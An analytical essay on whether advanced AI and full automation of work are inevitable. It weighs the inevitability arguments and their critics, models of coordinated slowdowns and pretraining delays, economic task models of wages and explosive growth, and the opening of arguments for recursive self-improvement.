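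The feedback also ran in opposite directions. Population growth went along with changes that later slowed it, while the spread of tractors made buying one more attractive, as dealers and repair shops multiplied and blacksmiths closed. It also helped that a falling share can approach zero without exhausting anything, whereas an infinite population is impossible.

This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. In 1900, coal looked like the cheap new means of getting energy that had replaced wind, water and wood. A forecaster who knew only that might have expected coal to remain dominant.

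The automation argument resembles the case of the horse, except that people can vote and may keep working at bottleneck tasks, which machines can't easily take over. The self-improvement argument resembles von Foerster's equation, with AI systems in place of people, so it needs evidence that nothing will slow AI research the way smaller families slowed population growth.

We can't tell from any of this how often limit arguments succeed. People remember Malthus and the doomsday equation partly because they were strikingly wrong, while a correct prediction soon looks obvious. Suppose that half of 100 limit arguments turn out right, and that people remember 10% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They would remember 5 successes and 25 failures, and might conclude that such arguments fail 83% of the time.

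To calculate a base rate, someone would have to choose a set of predictions before knowing how they turned out, such as every limit argument published in certain journals in a given decade, and then score them all. They would also need rules for scoring predictions that were only partly right, since Jevons was right about the end of growth but wrong about what would follow, and Keynes was right about income but wrong about working hours.

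## Whether a technology can be inevitable

The British government helped to end coal power on purpose, and governments can try to stop a new technology in the same way. In their essay of October 2025, Barnett and colleagues deny that this can work for good if the technology is valuable enough. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has four premises:

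1. Inventions come in a fixed order, because each one depends on earlier ones.
2. An invention appears soon after it becomes possible.
3. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI agents that replace workers entirely would give such an advantage.

Mechanize will find it easier to hire engineers who believe that refusing would change nothing. This is a reason to check the premises of the argument for inevitability, but not to reject them.

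### From "if" to "will"

Nick Bostrom proposed a more cautious claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and other works. According to the short reference page *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that if scientific and technological development does not stop, people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

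This claim describes an endpoint, without giving a date or an order of invention. It is also about capabilities, and a society can know how to do something without doing it. The condition matters too, because development in general could continue while work on one technology fades. If the yearly chance of building that technology starts at 1% and soon begins to halve every decade, the technology will probably never be built.

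*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how writers turned conditional claims like this into certain ones. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that we could be surer of a coming "singularity", a transformation caused by superhuman machines, than of the technical process behind it. Ten years later he gave three mechanisms: accelerating progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire to beat their competitors. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers who think such mechanisms guarantee the outcome from those who think they make it likely. They put Bostrom in the second group because he wrote that the outcome depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is certain.

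They also argue that the cautious group gets confidence from the other group. In 2014 Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, about 68% of whom the organisers had recruited through their own conferences. Only 31% of the people asked had replied, and those who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to reply. This criticism applies less to today's forecasts, because forecasters can now use measurements such as METR's.

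### How much order there is

Nobody could have built a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. But such dependencies fix the order only within a chain of inventions. Suppose there are ten weapons, each of which requires the one before, and ten defences that depend on one another in the same way. These dependencies rule out nearly all of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which people could otherwise develop the 20 inventions, but 184,756 remain, including one in which every defence comes before any weapon.

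In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago makes this point about computer security, where nothing forces people to develop ways to attack before ways to defend. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person.

### Simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues support the second premise with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886, for instance, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is normal and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He collected 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), and the psychologist Dean Simonton later assembled 1,546, according to Kelly (2010).

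A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. For that, someone has to count the single discoveries too. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%.
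- In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases.
- The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, out of about 6.3 million patents, or 0.02%.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a constant chance each year of making the discovery, the probability that nobody has made it falls as follows:

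| Yearly chance | Still undiscovered after 20 years | Still undiscovered after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% |

Clancy suggests that 10% might be realistic for important ideas, because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. He concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are robust but the more minor ones are not. This argument is weaker for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. When the Iron Curtain fell, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

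AI that can do people's jobs is part of the trunk, since its value is obvious to everyone. The second premise is therefore plausible for AI in general, but less so for any particular design or date. According to Drago, most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, and its release set off the present investment boom.

These figures also say little about refusal. Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them.

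### Separate civilisations

Barnett and colleagues also cite the similar inventions of isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from the Old World for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier essay on the same theme, adds that technologies appeared in much the same order on different continents.

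Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs instead of hitching the llamas to carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but people can push a wheelbarrow. The Spanish later brought wheeled vehicles to Mexico, so their use there today shows that useful inventions spread, not that every society makes them.

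The comparison also provides few independent trials. Spain got its zero from India by way of the Arab world, so the Old World counts as roughly one trial and the Americas as another. AI companies are even less independent of one another. As Borretti points out in *On Inevitability*, the same researchers move between them, and the companies adopt the same methods at about the same time. If they all build similar systems, it may be because they copy each other.

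### Refused technologies

The third premise has apparent counterexamples. Countries have prevented human cloning, and the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and oil did the same job at a similar cost. Cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else was as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread.

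They also cite Catholic monarchies that tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machines, and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. But in all these cases the technology already existed when governments tried to contain it, so people could copy it. No government was trying to prevent the first atomic bomb, either. The examples are therefore better evidence that a technology is hard to contain than that nobody can prevent its invention.

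Nuclear weapons also spread less than many people expected. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them, but only nine countries have them today. This history supports the claim that someone will build a decisive weapon, but not the claim that every country that could build one will. Barnett and colleagues need something closer to the second claim, because machines can do virtually all jobs only if nearly every country allows it.

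AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would not directly affect them. COVID-19 vaccine testing may be an example. In 2020, companies might have finished testing sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but they waited for people to catch the virus in daily life. The benefit would have come within months, so the reply about cloning doesn't apply. Barnett and colleagues could still say that ordinary trials were a good substitute.

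### Whether the thesis can be tested

Drago objects that this kind of answer is always available. Barnett and colleagues first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but they end with a narrower claim about technologies that give an overwhelming advantage. If people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can say its advantage was not overwhelming. The essay also allows for delay, so even a refusal that has lasted 50 years may be temporary.

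Drago is right about the thesis as it stands, but we can judge whether the two exceptions apply without knowing which technologies people refused. For example, we can compare the cost of nuclear and coal power, or estimate how long a clone takes to grow up. A testable version of the thesis might say that if a technology is at least twice as good as its best substitute and pays off within ten years, some country will build it within 30 years of its becoming feasible. Researchers could rate a list of technologies by these criteria before looking up what happened to them. The list would need to include technologies that most people have forgotten because nobody built them.

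The exception for substitutes also raises a problem for the fourth premise. If people with good AI tools can do nearly as well as agents that replace them, then by Barnett and colleagues' own rule the agents should be easy to refuse. They answer that a tool still needs a person to use it. How much this need affects the whole economy depends on how well machines can replace labour.

The size of the difference determines how strong the pressure is. Suppose two countries start with the same output. One refuses the agents and grows at 2% a year, while the other adopts them and grows at 12%. After ten years, the adopter's output is 2.5 times as large. If the agents add only half a percentage point to growth, the gap after ten years is about 5%, which a country might well accept.

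### Accidents, steering and concentration

A different objection is that history can depend on very small events. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported the warning as a real attack, nuclear war might have followed, and nobody would now be building large AI models.

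The best reply is that unpredictable events can still lead to a predictable end, as the fleas' jumps do. Losing one inventor or project matters little if many others are trying. But a nuclear war would affect all of them at once, so its effect would not average out. If the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ended AI research were 0.5% a year, the probability of reaching any technology 50 years away would be at most 78%. A war that research could recover from would only delay the endpoint.

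Drago's main objection is that people can choose which technologies to develop sooner. Governments subsidised solar and wind power before they could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States reached the Moon long before private demand would have funded it. He wants investors to do the same for AI that helps people work, including powerful tools for narrow purposes and models that act in a single user's interests. Such products might improve faster than agents sold to large firms because they might have more customers.

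Barnett and colleagues could accept the history and still defend their endpoint. Solar subsidies worked so well because solar power eventually became cheap enough for competition to favour it. Tools for human workers would also have to stay competitive with agents, and Drago admits that he can't guarantee this. But his examples refute the claim that we will develop technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose. The order could matter a great deal if it means that good defences exist before the systems they are meant to control.

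Borretti asks how something inevitable can depend on so few people. In his view there are only two frontier AI companies, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move slightly ahead. Only the United States and China are in the race. It is easier for all developers to refuse when there are few of them. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 81% with two developers and 35% with ten. A treaty could raise these chances by making each refusal depend on the others.

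However, the leading companies' competitors are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the leading American companies are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months. Costs also fall. If the cost of building a given system halved every year, a project that cost $100 billion today would cost about $100 million in ten years, and far more groups could afford it. Concentration therefore gives governments an opportunity that may not last. Borretti thinks they could use it, because China has as much reason as the United States to avoid a catastrophe. That requires both governments to believe that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

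### What would follow if it were inevitable

"This technology will be built", "delaying it is pointless" and "we should build it" are separate claims. For example, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. It also reports that in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

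Barnett and colleagues give a separate argument for the third claim. They expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures, so people would die because of a delay. That may be true, but the case for haste then depends on how large the benefits and risks are, not on whether automation is inevitable. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. If the same delay reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, it would save about 83 million lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. If it reduced that chance by only half a point, the delay would save fewer lives than it lost.

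Drago suspects that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable to recruit people, and says that anyone who really believed it would not need to act. But someone can consistently believe that an event is certain and work to make it happen sooner. Still, if engineers can speed up automation by joining Mechanize, they can also slow it down by refusing to. Drago notes that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. A company is unlikely to offer that much for someone it could easily replace.

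### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Anyone who expects others to build it has a reason to try to build it first. Borretti sees this reasoning in company executives and in officials who think about national security. He adds that many people who work on AI safety never consider preventing superintelligence because they assume it is coming.

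A simple game shows when this can happen. Two developers each choose to wait or race, and the table gives one developer's payoffs.

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose this developer thinks the other will race with probability q. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, so racing becomes the better choice once q exceeds one third. Both developers would prefer that neither raced, but if each is convinced that the other will, both will race and so make their beliefs true.

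If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the other developer does, so beliefs about the other developer no longer matter. Whether a belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling therefore depends partly on what the developers think they would win. The first game, with a payoff of 3, is closer to the truth if they agree with Borretti that superintelligence would be ruinous for whoever builds it, and the second is closer if they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming advantage. Believing that a technology is inevitable can attract money and talent to it, but can't make it work if it is technically impossible.

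In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he describes humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable. These views are consistent if people can choose how they build AI but not whether someone builds it. By his own reasoning, however, the belief that powerful AI is inevitable might also be self-fulfilling.

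Many employees of frontier AI companies think that the pressure to race is real but that governments could change it. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 of them said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

### What a six-week delay is worth

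In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down.

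In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

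| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single postponement because it applies to each new model. But the total delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

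The estimate of 2–3 days is for one company postponing one stage of its work, so it is not good evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view that resistance achieves little. The other estimates show that the form of a delay matters more than its nominal length. A two-week wait repeated throughout the period of rapid progress has several times the effect of a single six-week postponement.

Amodei has said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, which the estimates do not establish, postponing superintelligence by a year would require waiting about 174 days for each model. Lifland believes making the risk very small would require many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably need an agreement between the two countries.

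## Full automation of work

The argument for full automation starts from the premise that a machine could in principle do any task a person can. Barnett and colleagues rely on this premise, and the human brain gives it some support. Machines also keep getting cheaper. The share of tasks that people do therefore seems bound to fall to zero.

People who accept this argument often run four endpoints together.

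| Endpoint | What it claims | Why it does not follow from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Machines can do every task | |
| Adoption | Machines do every task | A machine may cost more than a person, or customers may insist on a person |
| Wage collapse | People can earn very little by working | People can still earn up to what it would cost to replace them |
| Explosive growth | World output grows by at least 30% a year | Land, energy or computing power may grow slowly |

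A wage collapse is also different from a fall in labour's share of income. Suppose workers receive 60% of all income today. If the economy grows 100-fold and their share falls to 5%, their total pay is still more than eight times what it was.

### The task model

Economists usually study automation with a task model, in which the economy's output comes from combining many tasks. Each task can be done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when some tasks are available in unlimited amounts, because the scarce tasks are bottlenecks.

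For example, suppose there are ten equally important tasks, each with a tenth of the workers and an output of 1. Let total output be the harmonic mean of the ten outputs (10 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which corresponds to σ = 0.5. At first, total output is 10/10, or 1.

If machines take over nine of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of each, the nine reciprocals fall to zero and total output rises to 10/1, or 10. If all the displaced workers then move to the tenth task, it has ten times as many workers and its output rises to 10, so total output becomes 10/(1/10), or 100.

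If people keep a share f of the tasks, output can rise at most 1/f-fold when workers stay in their current tasks and 1/f²-fold when they all move to the tasks that remain. With 99% of tasks automated, these limits are 100-fold and 10,000-fold. With 100% automated, there is no limit. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit by the same factor as automating the first 90%, so the result depends mostly on the last few percent of tasks.

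No real machine has unlimited output. If machines produce m times the original amount of each task they do, and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output is

1/((1 − f)/m + f²)

| Machine output per task (m) | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,025 | 10,000 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 | No cap |

Automating the last 1% of tasks adds nothing when m is 100, but when m is unlimited, it removes a 10,000-fold cap on output. As with the error-prone agent, the order of the limits matters. It determines whether bottlenecks cap growth or growth has no cap, and both are correct limits of the same formula. If m goes to infinity first, output levels off at 1/f². If f goes to zero first, output equals m and grows as long as the machines improve.

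The answer is just as sensitive to σ. If 90% of tasks are automated, machines are unlimited and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 27-fold when σ is 0.3, 100-fold when it is 0.5 and 10,000-fold when it is 0.75. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the US economy, but these are for substitution between capital and labour and may be too high for substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are.

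### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 19% with σ at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from an article Jones published that summer.

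This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by about 78%, a much larger gain but still a modest one for unlimited cognitive work.

Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones notes that an ordinary desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* explains that computers take such a small share of spending because they do a huge number of tasks at a price close to zero, and spending shifts towards whatever machines can't yet do.

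The computer example shows what happens when people still do a large share of the tasks. It is much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do the remaining tasks too. Jones accepts this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains but does not rule them out.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run cases. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. If the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, either result is possible.

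They run these cases at two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve as fast as they have across American private business, growth in the middle case reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The draft marks its numbers as preliminary, and they have already changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario.

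Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because it expects automation sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. But growth also explodes in the Jones and Tonetti model once the last bottleneck is removed, so much of the dispute is about how fast the economy approaches that limit.

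### Wages near the limit and at it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet workers keep about two-thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need labour. But if machines do every task, labour's share of income is zero.

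Two-thirds is therefore the limit property, while zero is the value in the limit system, the fully automated economy. That economy is a bad approximation to this nearly automated one, just as the infinite cylinder is to the long ellipsoid. The result requires the special assumptions that automation is the only form of technical progress and that it does not outpace investment in the machines.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds a similar discontinuity in wages. In its model, if σ is 0.5 and capital is unlimited, the highest possible wage at a given level of automation is proportional to 1/f². This ceiling is 100 times the wage without automation when 90% of work is automated and 10,000 times when 99% is. At 100%, it drops to the wage without automation.

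Wages can also collapse while some tasks still need people. In Korinek and Suh's example, with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, and once machines can do 91% of tasks, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does. By that point too many workers are competing for too few tasks. More capital would delay the fall by making labour scarce again, so wages depend on how quickly investment grows relative to automation.

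The race ends only if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Without a limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever if enough tasks are very hard to automate. If there is a limit, which is plausible because brains are finite, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save. In a mixed scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, so wages fall sharply and then recover after investment catches up.

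Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that computing power grows without bound. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing energy, must expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary work*, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay fixed without limiting growth.

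In the limit, machines do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work, even though machines could do it, because automating it isn't worth the computing power. No one's wage can exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Output keeps growing while wages stay below this cap, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

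This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different baselines. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Restrepo likewise compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power. Workers today already earn more because machines do some of the work, and under either result, they could still lose that gain.

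Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in a *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo acknowledges that scarce land or minerals would weaken the guarantee further, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

His figures also suggest how far away the limit is. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains still have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the machines. If labour's share followed this ratio, it would fall to half after 16 to 23 doublings of machine capacity, which would take 16 to 23 years at one doubling a year and twice as long at one every two years. The ratio ignores how efficiently software uses the machines, so these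 timescales illustrate the rate of convergence and are not a forecast.

### Comparative advantage

One reply to the automation argument is that people will always have something to trade, even with machines that are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo worked out the reasoning for trade between countries. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time the AI takes to cook a meal, it could have written 10 reports, while the person could have written only one, so total output is higher if the person cooks.

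This guarantees the person useful work but not a decent wage. If chips are so scarce that an hour of the AI's time costs $1,000, an AI-cooked meal costs $100, and the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If the AI's time costs $1 an hour, the meal costs 10 cents, and the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Farmers stopped using horses for a similar reason, when the horses' work became worth less than their upkeep.

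The reply therefore depends on computing power staying expensive relative to what people need to live on. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses it by comparing people to ants, which might still have something to offer a far more capable partner. The comparison also suggests a weakness in the reply, since people rarely trade with ants. Dealing with a much less capable partner can take more effort than the partner's work is worth.

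Restrepo also argues that comparative advantage can determine which work people do, but can't keep machines out of a bottleneck task. If people specialised in such a task while machines did everything else, its supply would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using machines for that task as well, even though people had a comparative advantage in it.

### Preference for people

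Customers may also value having a person do the work. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but spectators still pay to watch human champions. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest or judge, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after full automation becomes possible.

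Restrepo replies that machines can make up for a missing human touch with quantity. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and doubts that many people would insist on a human. This argument is persuasive for services that people buy for their results, such as medical treatment, but weak for sport, where the audience pays to see human effort. If people kept spending 5% of their income on activities they value for the human effort, labour would keep at least 5% of all income however rich the economy became.

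Customers' preference for human workers is a strong objection to the claim that machines will do every task, a reasonable objection to the claim that wages will collapse, and a much weaker objection to the claim that growth will be rapid. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that customers insist on people for 25% of tasks and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is only one third. Output could still rise eightfold if workers moved to those tasks, but growth would average 30% a year only if the rise took less than eight years.

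### Explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote the Mechanize essay with a third author, wrote their review while at the research group Epoch AI. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. One of their arguments is that AI could speed up research. Another, which doesn't depend on technological progress, is that people could use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output to invest in still more AI workers. Extra output can't be turned into more adult human workers within a year.

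In their simple model, this loop produces growth above 30% a year if the economy saves 20% of its output and the hardware to replace one worker costs at most about $15,000. They estimated that it does cost about $15,000, assuming software is as efficient as the brain and a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a brain does ten times as many, the hardware costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at the prices of the time. Cheaper hardware would make it more likely, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

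Restrepo gets steady growth instead of an explosion because he takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu assume a richer economy can build computing power faster. Whether growth explodes after full automation therefore depends partly on how quickly factories, power stations and chip plants can multiply.

A third argument concerns a one-time rise in output. If people still do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, as in the worked example. That is growth of about 30% a year if the rise takes 17 years, and less than 10% a year if it takes 50. They also point out that if machines only multiply the input to each task by ten, output can't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation.

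Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation, and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Several weak objections can still be strong together. If five of them each had a 10% chance of succeeding and the other four each had a 3% chance, and all were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 48%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which makes that chance lower.

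They give about even odds of explosive growth this century. In one place, these are the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, and in another, the odds of explosive growth if AGI arrives this century. If AGI had an 80% chance of arriving, the second version would imply a 40% chance overall. They argue only for this conditional estimate, and they warn against high confidence because the models have never been tested in such an economy. They later claim much more confidently that full automation is inevitable, but that claim is about adoption rather than growth.

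### Evidence so far

The most direct evidence on feasibility is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

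This increase is very fast and far larger than the sampling error of about six percentage points on the latest score. If the odds of success rose by the same factor over the next 13 months, the score would reach 95% in December 2027. But two measurements can't establish a trend, and the remaining projects may pose difficulties that the first 41% did not.

As with the error-prone agent, a small gain in reliability per step can produce a large rise in the score. If every project had 20 equally hard and independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 83% to 96% would produce the whole increase. The index excludes physical work and jobs such as tutoring that require dealing with a client throughout. It therefore covers only part of the work AI must be able to do for full automation to be feasible, and the excluded work may contain the bottlenecks.

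Evidence on adoption is more mixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income fell only from 65% to 58% over that period, which fits the weak-link model and counts against the idea that wages fall in step with automation. However, they got their task estimates by asking ChatGPT to research a list of tasks, and some of their other results change greatly if the true rate of automation was half their estimate.

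Cost can delay adoption long after a machine is able to do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A system that costs 1,000 times as much as a person would match the person's cost in ten years if its cost halved every year, and in less than three if it fell 13-fold every year.

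Benchmark costs don't include the work of fitting AI into a firm. Gwern's *'tech economics' directory* says that existing companies are built around people as the basic unit, so they have to be redesigned before they can use automation well. New firms that don't need this redesign may adopt it sooner.

Some workers may already be losing out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records up to mid-2025 to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown. This is evidence about adoption in entry-level jobs. It doesn't show a general wage collapse, and the data predate most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index.

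There is no sign yet of explosive growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". But ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion later. In the task model, most of the gain comes with automating the last few percent of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy whose growth will eventually explode looks the same for decades as one whose growth never will.

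## Recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

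That doesn't follow from the premise alone. Each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount, so ability could rise forever without ever passing a certain level.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He writes AI for human-level AI, AI+ for AI more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

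1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

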